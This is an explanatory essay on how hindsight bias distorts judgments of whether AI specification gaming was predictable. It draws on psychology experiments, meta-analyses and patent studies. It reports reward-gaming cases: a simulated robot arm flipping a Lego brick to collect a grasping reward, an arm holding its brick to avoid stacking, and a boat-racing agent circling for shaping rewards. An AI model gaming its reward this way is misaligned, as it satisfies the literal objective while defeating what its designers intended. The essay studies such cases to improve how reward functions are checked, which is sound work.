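# Hindsight bias in judging whether AI gaming behaviors were predictable

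## Specification gaming and hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after learning its outcome. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s in settings that include medical diagnoses, court cases and elections. It can also affect judgments about artificial intelligence, where people often ask whether designers should have expected a system to game its objective by satisfying the objective's wording but defeating its purpose. Someone who first reads about such behavior with the cause already explained can easily find it obvious, but that impression is weak evidence about what anyone could have expected before the system ran.

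### The Lego-stacking robot

*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) describes work at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The arm had six joints and three fingers, and had 7.5 seconds of simulated time for each attempt. The team used reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) acts by trial and error and a rule written by the designers turns the results into a number, the reward. Training makes actions followed by more reward more likely, so the designers' purpose influences the agent only through this rule.

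Rewarding the agent only for the finished stack did not work. An untrained arm moves more or less at random and hardly ever leaves one brick on top of another, so the agent had nothing to learn from. The team therefore added smaller rewards for intermediate steps, which is called reward shaping. In the published version, reaching the first brick earns 0.125, grasping it earns 0.25 and stacking it earns 1. The grasping reward needs some way to detect a grasp from the positions of objects in the simulator, and height looks like a good one. A brick lies on the table unless something holds it up, so if it is well above the table, the arm has presumably lifted it.

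At one point in the design, the agent collected the grasping reward if the bottom face of the red brick was more than 3 centimeters above the table. The designers wanted the agent to grip the red brick and start moving it toward the top of a blue one.

Readers who want to test their own foresight can stop here, list the ways an arm might collect that reward without grasping anything, and assign a probability to each.

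Under this rule, the agent turned the red brick upside down. The face that counted as the bottom was then on top, high enough to meet the condition, so the agent got its reward without lifting or stacking the brick. The words "bottom face" stand out to a reader who knows this outcome. Before learning it, the same reader could have taken them as a detail about where on the brick to measure, and might as easily have guessed that the arm would knock the brick into the air or prop it against its neighbor.

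The case became well known through a DeepMind blog post, *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), whose wording has a flaw that matters for judging predictability. The post describes the reward as being for the height of the bottom face, which suggests that a higher face earned more. In a comment on the copy posted to the discussion forum LessWrong, a reader asked why the arm had not put the brick upside down on top of the blue one, where its bottom would have been higher still. A reply, evidently from one of the post's authors, explained that the reward was a fixed amount for passing the 3-centimeter mark. Flipping the brick on the table therefore earned as much as flipping it on top of the blue brick, and took less work. A careful reader who already knew the outcome had reasoned from a slightly wrong version of the rule and arrived at a different trick from the one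 the agent used.

Popov and colleagues mention the episode in half a sentence, where they list it among several "unexpected failure cases" and attribute it to a grasping reward that used the wrong reference point on the brick. Their published table of rewards still contains a 3-centimeter condition for the grasp, with the comment that meeting it is "only possible if the arm is holding the brick". The comment is reasonable when the reference point is sensible, but a designer could have written it about the faulty rule in equally good faith.

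Specification gaming is behavior that satisfies an AI system's literal objective without achieving what its designers intended. A *loophole* is the gap between the stated objective and the intended one. In the Lego case, it is every situation where the brick's bottom face is high but the arm isn't holding the brick. An *exploit* is a particular behavior that takes advantage of a loophole, such as flipping the brick. One loophole can allow several exploits, as the forum reader's question showed, so foreseeing a loophole takes less foresight than predicting a particular exploit. A designer might notice that height is an imperfect sign of a grasp without ever thinking of an upside-down brick.

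Whether a behavior counts as gaming depends on what the designers wanted. Krakovna and colleagues compare the flipped brick with Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that startled human experts and proved pivotal in its game against Lee Sedol. People had expected neither solution, and Krakovna and colleagues concede that there is no objective way to separate desirable unexpected solutions from undesirable ones. An earlier collection of cases, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, limits the term to behaviors that are clearly hacks and excludes solutions that are merely poor. The Lego project produced examples of both. One agent learned a grip that was no use for stacking, which is just a bad solution. Another gamed the reward through a different loophole than the flip. It held on to its brick and never stacked it, because it would have stopped receiving the grasping reward before it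 reached the stacking reward.

### What hindsight bias distorts

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the 1975 paper that opened the field, uses the term *outcome knowledge* for knowing how an event turned out when judging it. Fischhoff gave students short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a British campaign in Nepal in 1814, and told some of them how the event had ended. Those students judged the ending they had read more probable than the other students did, even when it was false. Asking them to answer as if they did not know the ending removed little of the difference. He named the effect *creeping determinism*, the tendency to see a reported outcome as having been relatively inevitable. The word "creeping" distinguishes it from philosophical determinism, a belief people hold knowingly.

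Attempts to replicate the original experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, lists one success and two failures. But the evidence for the bias extends well beyond that experiment. In *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) put the literature at more than 800 papers, on subjects as varied as auditing, athletics and terrorist attacks.

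It can be reasonable to give a higher estimate after the event. Someone who has seen the flip should expect more flips from other arms trained on height, and Fischhoff grants that a judge who had watched several near-identical wars could properly revise the odds after one more. For Roese and Vohs, what matters is whether the knowledge is applied to the present or to an earlier moment. In a malpractice case they describe, a second physician has a recent X-ray with an unmistakable tumor and testifies that a colleague should have found it in an earlier film that looks fine to the unaided eye. The new film is useful for treating the patient now, but it is a poor basis for judging what the first physician could see. Similarly, the flip is a good reason to check reference points in the next reward function, but it is hindsight bias for someone who has learned of it to say that the 2017 team had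 the same information.

Blank, Nestler and colleagues argue in *How many hindsight biases are there?* that hindsight bias has three separable and partly independent components. Each would lead to a different remark about the Lego robot.

*Memory distortion* is recalling one's earlier prediction as closer to the outcome than it was. Suppose an engineer put the chance of a fake grasp at 5 percent before training, but a year later remembers having said 30 percent and claims, "I said it would happen." Detecting this error requires a record of her original estimate. Popov and colleagues' paper reports rewards and failures but no forecasts, so it can't be used to check anyone's recollection.

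An *inevitability impression* is the belief that the outcome had to happen, in this case that any agent trained on that rule would have flipped the brick. The wording of the rule cannot establish this claim about the system, because actually lifting the brick also satisfied the faulty condition and could lead to the larger reward for stacking. The agent's eventual behavior depended on what its early, near-random movements happened to reach and on how hard each maneuver was for that arm. To support the claim, someone would have to train several agents on the faulty rule and count how many learned to flip the brick.

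A *foreseeability impression* is the belief that one could have known the outcome beforehand. Someone who says "I would have spotted that" is making a claim about themselves, which can be false even if the flip was close to certain. A designer who did not know which point on the brick the simulator measured had no way to predict the flip, however strongly the arm's mechanics favored it. People can also foresee outcomes that are not inevitable. A cautious colleague might have listed an upside-down brick among ten possible problems and given it a one in twenty chance.

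Researchers disagree about how closely the components of hindsight bias are related. Roese and Vohs arrange them as levels, with foreseeability at the top, so people who feel they knew the outcome all along will also tend to feel it was bound to happen. *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* treats them as independent manifestations that can occur alone or together. The disagreement makes little practical difference when judging a gaming case, because under either view, showing that an exploit was likely does not show that anybody could have named it.

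The two impressions can even move in opposite directions. Explaining a failure can make it seem inevitable, while the wish to protect one's self-esteem makes it seem unforeseeable. Roese and Vohs suggest that people who controlled a situation that went wrong tend to say they could not have foreseen the failure, while bystanders tend to say they knew it would happen. The Lego case loosely fits this pattern. The designers called the flip unexpected, while two LessWrong readers of *Specification gaming*, who had no part in the work, found the post well written but mostly obvious already. However, these readers were commenting on the post's general argument, not criticizing the robot's designers. The designers may simply have been surprised and the readers well informed.

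Knowing about hindsight bias probably will not make the flip look less obvious. According to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, although helping them reconstruct the earlier point of view might help.

### Why the judgment matters

Suppose a designer reads about the flip, decides that anyone could have seen it in the rule, and then checks a reward function of her own. She finds nothing like the flip and concludes that her function has no loopholes. That conclusion is only as good as her belief that reading a rule reveals its loopholes, and she holds that belief partly because past exploits seemed visible once she knew about them. Fischhoff described the general form of this problem, in which people who underestimate how often the past surprised them put their ways of anticipating the world to weak tests and find little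 reason to change them. Roese and Vohs cite some experimental support from a study of bets on horse races, in which participants whom the experimenters had nudged toward hindsight bias became more confident and more willing to place similar bets again.

It is less certain whether the bias does lasting damage to learning. Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007), in *Hindsight Bias*, found surprisingly little research that addressed the link directly, and noted that some scholars regard the bias as a by-product of a memory that updates itself sensibly. AI designers have a separate reason to worry about trusting inspection too much. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a stronger learning algorithm may find an intricate way around a slight misspecification that a weaker one would have missed. A rule that passed inspection and caused no trouble with one agent can therefore fail with a stronger one.

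Hindsight bias also makes people too quick to blame. Roese and Vohs describe a manager who hires someone with solid credentials and strong recommendations. When the employee does badly, senior management discovers "warning signs" and marks the manager down. The phrase "bottom face" in the Lego reward function is a warning sign of this sort. Every reward function contains dozens of such choices, about where to measure and when to give reward, and nearly all of them turn out to be harmless. Studies of legal judgment have found that hindsight bias makes people more punitive, and in organizations it can make staff wary of new initiatives they may later be blamed for. The Lego flip is public because the team volunteered it, in a paper about something else and in an accompanying video. Researchers who expect scorn for an "obvious" mistake have less reason to disclose it.

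People can also accept "nobody could have known" too easily. The flip was not the first published case of its kind. In 2016 Amodei and Clark described an agent in a boat-racing game that went round in circles hitting the same targets, because each hit gave it a shaping reward whether or not it finished the race. Anyone who added shaping rewards in 2017 therefore had a public reason to expect that some of them would go wrong. Popov and colleagues themselves write that shaping typically alters the solution to the problem, and that on a complex task a small mistake can make learning fail completely. They wrote this after their own failures, so it does not show what they believed at the outset.

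It may be fair to call the flip unexpected but still wrong to use that as an excuse for not looking for exploits at all. The distinction hardly matters for a simulated brick, but when a system acts on people or machinery, a team that accepts the excuse leaves an avoidable failure in place for whoever writes the next objective. In this case, the researchers could easily have exposed the loophole before training by placing the brick in a few odd orientations and checking the reward, provided that someone had thought of turning the brick over.

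## How much knowing the outcome changes a judgment

A reader who already knows about the upside-down brick will probably overestimate the chance that anyone would have thought of it. Most claims about predictability would still hold if the overestimate were a few percentage points, but they would be nearly worthless if it were fifty. Psychologists have measured this effect in judgments about wars, therapy cases, general-knowledge questions and inventions. Their participants were not judging AI systems, so applying the figures to an AI exploit is an extrapolation.

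### Fischhoff's three experiments

The students in Fischhoff's 1975 paper came from two Israeli universities. They read passages of about 150 words, each with four possible outcomes. The events were the British campaign against the Gurkas of Nepal, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967, and the cases of two psychotherapy patients. For each event, Fischhoff randomly divided the students into five groups. One group read only the passage. The other four also read a final sentence that presented one of the outcomes as true, a different one for each group. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome was based on the passage, with the four estimates adding up to 100 percent. Because every outcome, true or not, went to one of the groups, students who recognized the real one could not have produced the overall pattern.

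Fischhoff ran two of the events twice with different classes, which gave him 24 reported outcomes in total. In all 24 cases, students who were told the outcome rated it more likely, on average, than uninformed students did. The difference was statistically significant in 22 individual cases. The differences ranged from 3.6 to 23.4 percentage points and averaged 10.8.

Individual students varied a good deal around those averages. Slightly over 70 percent of the informed students rated the reported outcome above the uninformed average. Only 2.1 percent treated it as certain by giving it a probability of 100 percent, and none of the uninformed students gave any outcome that much.

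Fischhoff also asked the students to rate how relevant each statement in the passage was to the outcome, on a seven-point scale. One statement about the Nepal campaign was that the British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who read no outcome rated it 4.28 on average, compared with 5.78 for those who read that the British had won and 4.11 for those who read that the Gurkas had won. Knowing the outcome shifted the students' attention from some statements to others, without making the passages seem more relevant as a whole. The words "bottom face" in the Lego rule may stand out to readers who know the outcome for the same reason.

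Students in this first experiment were not asked to disregard the ending. Fischhoff's second experiment tested whether people can do so, as someone who says "I would have expected that" claims to have done. He gave 80 students in a statistics class the same passages, always with an ending, and told them to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. On average, they still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher than uninformed students had. The difference between this and the 10.8 points in the first experiment was small enough to be chance.

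The 9.2 points measure *hindsight inflation*, which is the probability that informed judges say they would have given minus the probability that uninformed judges give. The uninformed judges' probability is a *foresight judgment*, meaning a probability or list of possibilities that someone gives without knowing the outcome.

One weakness of the second experiment is that Fischhoff reused the earlier classes' answers instead of testing a new uninformed group, so he did not randomly assign students to the groups he compared. British victory had gained 23.4 points among English-speaking students in the first experiment, but it gained only 0.4 among the Hebrew-speaking students who tried to ignore it. Fischhoff saw no apparent reason other than sampling error for the weak results on this event. Each group had about 20 people, so the averages over many outcomes are more reliable than any single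 row of his tables.

Telling students to ignore the outcome did not bring their relevance ratings back to those of students who had never learned it. Students told to disregard a British victory believed they would have seen the importance of the officers' late caution anyway. Fischhoff compared 184 ratings from students told to ignore the outcome with those of uninformed students. In 128 of them, the rating had shifted in the same direction as it had for students who were free to use the outcome.

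His third experiment comes closest to a judgment about an AI system's designers. He asked 94 students to guess the answers of students at other universities who had not known the ending. Some of the 94 had read an ending and the rest had not. Those who had read one guessed that the other students gave the reported outcome a higher probability, by 8.7 percentage points on average, and their guesses were higher for 14 of the 16 reported outcomes. A critic who says that the Lego team should have expected the flip is making the same kind of guess about people who did not know the outcome.

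The students' guesses about others were also close to the answers students in the other experiments gave for themselves. Fischhoff concluded that people judge what similar others thought by imagining what they themselves would have thought in the same position. If so, a critic who overrates her own foresight will probably overrate the designers' foresight too, and may blame them for missing something she would also have missed.

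None of the three experiments tested memory distortion, because the students had no earlier predictions to recall. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth studied it separately, using forecasts of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union.

### What the effect does to an unlikely exploit

An average gain of 10.8 points cannot simply be added to the probability of an exploit, because the significance of a ten-point rise depends on the starting probability. Fischhoff's outcomes had average foresight probabilities between 6.3 and 44 percent. A rise from 5 to 15 percent triples the probability, whereas a rise from 45 to 55 percent hardly changes what anyone would do about it.

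Fischhoff also expressed the effect of knowing the outcome in odds, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. English-speaking students who read no outcome gave British victory a probability of 33.8 percent, or odds of 0.51 (33.8 / 66.2). Those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2 percent, or odds of 1.34. Knowing the outcome therefore multiplied the odds by about 2.6 (the odds ratio).

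Over the 24 reported outcomes, the ratio averaged 1.96 and ranged from 1.2 to 3.5. On average, then, reporting an outcome roughly doubled its perceived odds. Fischhoff described this as roughly doubling the perceived likelihood, which holds for small probabilities, but large probabilities grow much less.

The table shows what these ratios would do to an exploit, depending on the probability that people gave it in foresight.

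| Foresight probability | Odds × 1.2 (smallest ratio) | Odds × 2 (about average) | Odds × 3.5 (largest ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 3.4% |
| 5% | 5.9% | 9.5% | 15.6% |
| 20% | 23.1% | 33.3% | 46.7% |
| 50% | 54.5% | 66.7% | 77.8% |

If designers would have given an exploit a 5 percent chance before training, its odds were 5 to 95. Doubling those odds raises the probability to about 9.5 percent, and even the largest ratio raises it only to about 16 percent. Outcome knowledge would have to multiply the odds by 19 to make the exploit look as likely as not. An effect of the size Fischhoff measured therefore does not, on its own, make an unlikely exploit look obvious.

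Unlikely outcomes might be a special case, since Fischhoff found that the ratio tended to be larger at lower foresight probabilities. Part of that pattern may be an artifact, because both quantities are calculated from the uninformed group's average. If a small group happens to give an outcome too low a probability, the outcome will look both unlikely and strongly affected by knowing the outcome.

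The least likely of his four outcomes for George, a therapy patient, gives a more direct check. Uninformed students gave it a 6.3 percent chance, while students who read that it had happened gave it 12.3 percent, an odds ratio of 2.1. In the second experiment, students who were trying to ignore that knowledge gave it 19.6 percent, an odds ratio of 3.6. In the third, where students guessed what others had said, knowing the outcome raised the figure from 7.8 to 17.8 percent, an odds ratio of 2.6. The groups were small, but in all three comparisons students who knew the outcome still put its chance below 20 percent.

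The calculation can also be reversed to estimate what people would have said without knowing the outcome. Suppose a group of engineers who know about an exploit say, on average, that they would have given it a 30 percent chance. If outcome knowledge doubled their odds, an uninformed group would have said about 18 percent, and if it multiplied them by 3.5, about 11 percent. This is a rough correction for a group's average, and it can't show what any particular engineer would have said, because individuals in these experiments differed widely and many showed no effect.

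Fischhoff's uninformed students saw the eventual outcome listed as one of four possibilities, but a designer checking a reward function has no such list and may never think of the exploit, let alone give it a probability. The calculation in either direction therefore leaves out part of what a reader gains from hearing about the flip, because the odds ratios only describe how people reweigh a possibility they have already been given.

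### Replications and meta-analyses

Later researchers usually report the size of the effect as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers (the standard deviation). If the answers follow a bell curve, half of the informed judges lie above the uninformed average when *d* is zero, and about 69 percent do when *d* is 0.5. Fischhoff's figure of slightly over 70 percent would correspond to a *d* a little above 0.5.

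Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, found a value close to that with a much larger sample. They repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the outcome, and found an average *d* of 0.60 among 890 participants. Their second study, with 608 participants, tested the kind of forward-looking judgment that Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) introduced in *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, and found a *d* of 0.40.

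The same experiment gave a different result in Brazil. In *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study of Fischhoff (1975)*, Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025) tested 431 people and found no significant difference between informed and uninformed judgments. They concluded that the original experiment replicates poorly. When they pooled all their comparisons in an exploratory analysis, the effect size (*d*) was only 0.12.

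The abstract of the preprint's first version gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.37 for that last figure. Such intervals are normally roughly centered on the estimate, but the middle of this one is 0.22, so one of the numbers may be a misprint. If the interval is correct, it excludes zero, which would mean that the effect was small rather than absent. FORRT lists a third version of the preprint, which would be a better source for the interval.

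The other failed replication in FORRT's atlas, Pinto's 2024 *Replication and extension of Fischhoff (1975)*, may not be independent of the Brazilian one. Both studies added questions about depressive symptoms, and they report their main result in almost identical sentences. If both entries describe the same data, the atlas contains one success and one failure, and the success had about twice as many participants. Chen and colleagues' result therefore carries more weight, but the Brazilian result is a good reason not to assume that 0.60 holds for every population and set of materials.

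Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, put the typical effect between those two. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found an average correlation of .17 between knowing the outcome and the judgment people gave. For two groups of equal size, that corresponds to a *d* of about 0.35. They called the effect small and suggested that it might be less worrying than researchers commonly assumed. They also estimated that it would change the decisions of a minimum of 0 percent of people and a maximum of 7 to 27 percent, depending on how familiar the task was and what kind of outcome information people received.

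Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004) found nearly the same effect size in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*. Across 252 effects from 95 studies, the average *d* was 0.39, with a confidence interval of 0.36 to 0.42. If judgments follow a bell curve, about 65 percent of judges who knew the outcome would fall above the average of those who didn't, compared with 50 percent if knowing the outcome had no effect. Only 12 of the 95 studies were unpublished, so the average may be too high if researchers tend not to publish studies that find no effect.

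Guilbault and colleagues found larger effects for almanac questions, which test general knowledge, than for real events and case histories, and larger effects for neutral outcomes than for good or bad ones. The story of a gamed reward function is a case history, usually about a failure, so both comparisons suggest a somewhat smaller effect than average, other things being equal. Effects were no smaller in studies designed to reduce the bias, so a critic's sincere effort to be fair is not much reason to assume less bias.

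### Why inventions are a closer comparison

The flip was a solution to a problem, and somebody had to think of it before anyone could judge how likely it was. The same is true of inventions, which patent law requires people to judge in hindsight. An invention qualifies for a US patent only if it would not have been obvious, at the relevant time, to a person of ordinary skill in the field, but the jurors and judges who apply this test in court have already seen the invention.

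Mandel (2006), in *Patently Non-Obvious*, tested how seeing an invention affects judgments of whether it was obvious, using mock jurors and simplified facts from litigated patents. In one scenario, an inventor wanted to teach baseball players to throw different pitches without individual coaching. In another, the inventor wanted to give a fishing lure a salty taste. All participants read about the existing products and the problem. In half the conditions, they then judged whether a solution would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill. In the other half, they also read a description of the actual solution, which was a baseball with finger positions marked on it or a lure with salt mixed into the plastic.

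*A Nonobvious Comparison*, a 2016 article by Mandel, combined the baseball results with those of an identical study he ran later. Thirty-four percent of participants called a solution obvious without seeing the marked ball, and 71 percent did after seeing it. For the lure, the share rose from 23 to 54 percent. Telling the mock jurors about hindsight bias and instructing them to avoid it did not significantly reduce the difference.

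Other accounts give somewhat different numbers, though the effect is large in all of them. *Not So Obvious After All* (Lunney and Johnson, 2012) reports the original baseball result as 24 and 76 percent. If that is right, the repeat study must have found a smaller gap, because combining the two studies reduced the difference from 52 points to 37. For the lure, the paper gives 59 percent where Mandel gives 54, although both cite the same page of the 2006 article.

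A jump of 37 points in Mandel's results is not directly comparable with 10.8 points in Fischhoff's, because Mandel counted yes-or-no answers, and a modest change of opinion can switch many people's answers. If opinions follow a bell curve with a cutoff for "obvious", Mandel's gaps correspond to a *d* of roughly 0.8 to 1.0, still at least twice the average in the meta-analyses.

The most plausible reason for the difference is that Mandel's uninformed participants had to think of a solution themselves, though his design cannot confirm this. Those who couldn't think of one had good reason to answer that a solution was not obvious. Fischhoff's uninformed students didn't have this difficulty because they had the list. If this explanation is right, someone who reads about an exploit gains both an idea that might not have occurred to her and the knowledge that it worked. The odds ratios from the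 1975 experiments would measure only the effect of knowing that it worked.

Lunney and Johnson dispute that Mandel measured a bias at all, and one of their objections applies directly to AI cases. Mandel asked the uninformed group whether *a* solution was obvious and the informed group whether *this* solution was, so the uninformed group also had to consider whether any solution existed. A study of the Lego robot would make the same mistake if it asked one group whether an agent would find some way to fake a grasp, and another whether the flip was obvious. Many people would confidently say yes to the first question without having thought of the flip, so the two questions would not measure the same kind of foresight.

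They also object that the scenarios gave too little detail. In a real trial, the patent holder's lawyers would describe the failed attempts and long nights that preceded the invention. Participants who have only a page of background, without such evidence, may reasonably judge how hard the problem was from the solution itself. Public accounts of AI exploits often give even less detail. Popov and colleagues describe the flip in half a sentence, which doesn't mention the other tricks the arm might have found or the reward terms that worked as intended.

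Lunney and Johnson gave students a scenario about an inexpensive toothbrush that had to clean between the teeth as well as floss does and behind them as well as an ultrasonic brush does. Of the students who saw no solution, 48 percent said that one would be obvious. Of those who read a description of the actual brush, 70 percent said so. Another group saw four possible designs and learned that one had been developed and patented and the other three had never been invented, but not which was which. In this group, 38 percent thought the actual design would have been obvious, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 48 percent.

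This result is fragile. The 22-point difference between no solution and one solution only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.04), which suggests that the groups were small. Lunney and Johnson also say they can't tell why the effect disappeared. The alternatives may have supplied useful context, or the students may have needed to know which design had succeeded before it looked obvious. Still, the result suggests that reading about an idea doesn't always make it seem obvious. The Lego robot's flip might look less obvious than it does in the usual telling if an account listed it with three other plausible tricks and didn't say which one the agent used.

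Lunney and Johnson's broadest objection has less force for AI than for patents. They argue that the answers of people who don't know the outcome are not necessarily the right ones for patent law, so a departure from those answers is not necessarily a bias. They care about whether society needed to offer a patent to obtain the invention, and information from after the event can help settle that. A claim that designers could have foreseen an exploit is about what they could have expected with the information they had, so the right standard is the judgment of comparable people who don't know the outcome.

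Mandel's percentages do not transfer to AI designers. His participants were laypeople judging on behalf of an imagined expert, while the people who write reward functions usually know their simulators well. Mandel also told every participant what problem the inventor was trying to solve. A designer may not realize there is a problem to look for, because a faulty grasping reward looks finished until an agent exploits it.

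### Confidence in the next judgment

People who overestimate how predictable past exploits were might also become overconfident about predicting the next one. Fischhoff raises this possibility in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research*, where he calls underestimating how much one has to learn a form of overconfidence.

Silverstein's doctoral dissertation at the University of Oregon, *Hindsight and Numeric Confidence* (2025), tested the idea directly. Silverstein wrote that researchers had long speculated about the effect but that he knew of no empirical evidence for it, although Roese and Vohs had cited a horse-racing study as support. In his first study, 842 online participants trained on an unfamiliar task, choosing between answers to mathematical problems. Some trained in hindsight, judging whether they would have been right. Others trained in foresight, answering with or without feedback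 on whether they were correct. All then answered test problems and reported their confidence.

Participants who had trained in hindsight were more confident about the coming problems than those who had trained in foresight without feedback, but not more confident than those who had received feedback. Unexpectedly, the difference appeared to come from a fall in confidence among the people who had trained in foresight, not a rise among those who had trained in hindsight. A second study, with 199 undergraduates, reproduced the key findings.

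Silverstein also fitted a statistical model in which a person making a decision gradually collects evidence until they have enough to choose. In this model, people who trained in hindsight collected evidence more slowly, and settled for less of it, than people who trained in foresight with feedback. They were less careful than that group but no more confident.

Arithmetic problems are very different from reward functions, so we can't infer from this study how much a designer's confidence would change. But the study does suggest a more specific worry about learning from known exploits. Reading a collection of solved cases may leave a designer as confident as she was before, when trying to predict each exploit before reading the answer might have made her less confident.

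## Why a loophole looks obvious once it has been described

The Lego team, unlike Fischhoff's students, had no list of outcomes to judge. To predict the flip, a designer would have had to picture the brick upside down, notice that the arm would then collect the grasping reward, and estimate how likely an arm was to do this. A reader can skip to the last step because the story already describes the flip. Most accounts of gaming also include an explanation, which can make the exploit seem inevitable.

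### Recognizing an exploit and thinking of one

People who have just seen a solution tend to forget how hard it was to find. In 2001, Hom and Ciaramitaro observed that people misjudge when the answer to an anagram or an insight problem became obvious (cited in Blank, Musch and Pohl). The title of Hom and Ciaramitaro's paper begins with an anagram, GTIDHNIHS. Most people need a while to unscramble it, but anyone who knows that it spells "hindsight" can check the letters in seconds and may wonder why it was difficult. Similarly, people who know what a blurred image shows believe that they recognized it much earlier, as it came into focus, than they did.

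It also takes only a moment to check that flipping the brick satisfies the Lego rule, but finding that trick requires searching through everything a robot arm could do to a brick.

An experiment about cars gives some idea of how much people overlook when nobody names the possibilities for them. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied diagrams that sort a system's possible failures into categories, using the example of a car that fails to start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that 93 people saw the full version, which had six named categories (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. They estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged in each.

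Two groups of students saw versions of the diagram with three of the six categories missing. Their instructions warned them that the remaining categories probably did not cover everything. A student who noticed the gaps would have moved all the missing failures into "all other problems". People with the full diagram had put 7.8 percent of failures there and another 39 percent under starting, ignition and mischief. Students whose diagram lacked those three categories should therefore have put about 46.8 percent under "all other problems", but they put 14 percent there.

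| Who judged | Categories missing from the diagram | Share they gave to "all other problems" | Share that would have covered the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

A dead battery is a well-known reason for a car not to start, but the students who were given no battery, fuel or engine category moved only about 28 percent of the missing failures into "other".

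The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the gaps as laypeople. The figures suggest a somewhat larger difference, since the mechanics recovered about 41 percent of the missing share and students who saw the same diagram recovered 16 percent, but the groups of mechanics were very small. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully for what was missing. Experienced reward designers can therefore expect to overlook less than a layperson would, but still a good deal.

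None of these people had learned an outcome, so the experiment did not measure hindsight bias, and applying its results to AI exploits is an inference. Before training, an exploit that nobody has thought of belongs to the designer's equivalent of "all other problems", a category whose likelihood she probably underestimates. Once someone describes the exploit, it becomes a separate, named possibility. When she looks back, she judges that possibility and may not notice that she had not identified it before training.

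Naming a cause can by itself make people judge it much more likely. When the diagram included starting, ignition and mischief, people attributed 39 percent of failures to them. When it omitted them, people gave the whole "other" category 14 percent, so the three causes had at most that much. Naming them therefore multiplied their odds by at least 3.9. The figure is about the same for the other group of students and about 2.2 for the mechanics. The students' figures are well above the average doubling that Fischhoff measured for outcomes already on a list, which fits the larger effects that Mandel found with inventions. The comparison is rough because the diagram named whole categories of familiar faults, while an exploit is usually a single unfamiliar trick.

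Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three other explanations for the result. The missing causes may not come to mind (availability), people may be unsure which category a cause belongs in (ambiguity), or they may trust whoever drew the diagram to have included the important causes (credibility). The credibility explanation would not apply to a designer who writes her own list of possible exploits, but it could apply to a team that inherits a checklist from another project.

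A second car experiment repeated the finding, and people who saw a shortened diagram also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. If designers react the same way, a team that can name only two ways to game its reward will tend to conclude that gaming is unlikely.

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can imagine or recall it. Slovic and colleagues point out that discussing an improbable hazard can therefore make it seem more probable, whatever the evidence. In their example, leading scientists in recombinant DNA research drew public attention to remote risks of contamination by newly created organisms, and soon regretted it when people in the debate forgot how hypothetical those risks were. Similarly, an account of the Lego robot makes an upside-down brick very easy to imagine, but not the other tricks that would have satisfied the rule.

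### How an explanation makes an exploit seem inevitable

Nestler, Blank and Von Collani, in *Hindsight bias and causal attribution*, connect creeping determinism with how people assign causes. Under their causal model theory, someone who learns an outcome looks for earlier conditions and considers whether each could have caused it. When she finds one that fits, the outcome starts to look necessary. The theory implies that an outcome seems more inevitable with a convincing cause than without one.

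A short description may be enough to make a flaw look obvious, as an accident at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama shows. The electrical cables for the plant's safety systems ran too close together, so a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems. That sentence makes it hard to see how the engineers could have expected any other outcome, but it leaves out everything else the systems shared without harm. An engineer inspecting the plant before the fire would have had to pick out the cables from among all those shared features.

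Accounts of specification gaming usually describe only the reward term that the agent exploited. In the Lego case, the agent also earned rewards for reaching the brick and for stacking it, each with its own measurements and conditions. The designers had no reason yet to suspect any of these terms, but a reader who sees only the grasping reward has just one place to look for the flaw.

In experiments with very short scenarios, people showed hindsight bias when a causal factor explained the actual outcome better than it explained the other possible outcome. The bottom-face rule does not meet this condition, because it also rewarded a proper lift. The usual story leaves this out, so it still feels complete.

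Video may make the loophole look even more obvious. Roese and Vohs warn that new technologies for visualizing data could unintentionally increase hindsight bias. They do not discuss recordings of robots, but a clip of the flip shows one sequence of movements leading to one result and none of the training attempts that went differently.

### What surprise does

Some exploits astonish nearly everyone who hears of them, so people do not always feel that they knew it all along. Psychologists have disagreed about how surprise affects hindsight bias. Some held that the bias grows with surprise and is absent only when the outcome is unsurprising. Others held that very surprising outcomes reduce the bias or even reverse it. Pezzo (2003), in *Surprise, defence, or making sense*, proposed that the effect of surprise depends on whether people can explain the outcome.

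In Pezzo's model, people try to make sense of an unexpected outcome. Those who succeed usually show more hindsight bias, while those who fail remain surprised, and their bias shrinks or reverses. Expected outcomes also produce little bias, because people hardly need to make sense of them. The bias therefore depends on the surprise that remains after someone has tried to explain the outcome, which Pezzo calls resultant surprise. Pezzo reports that four experiments support the model.

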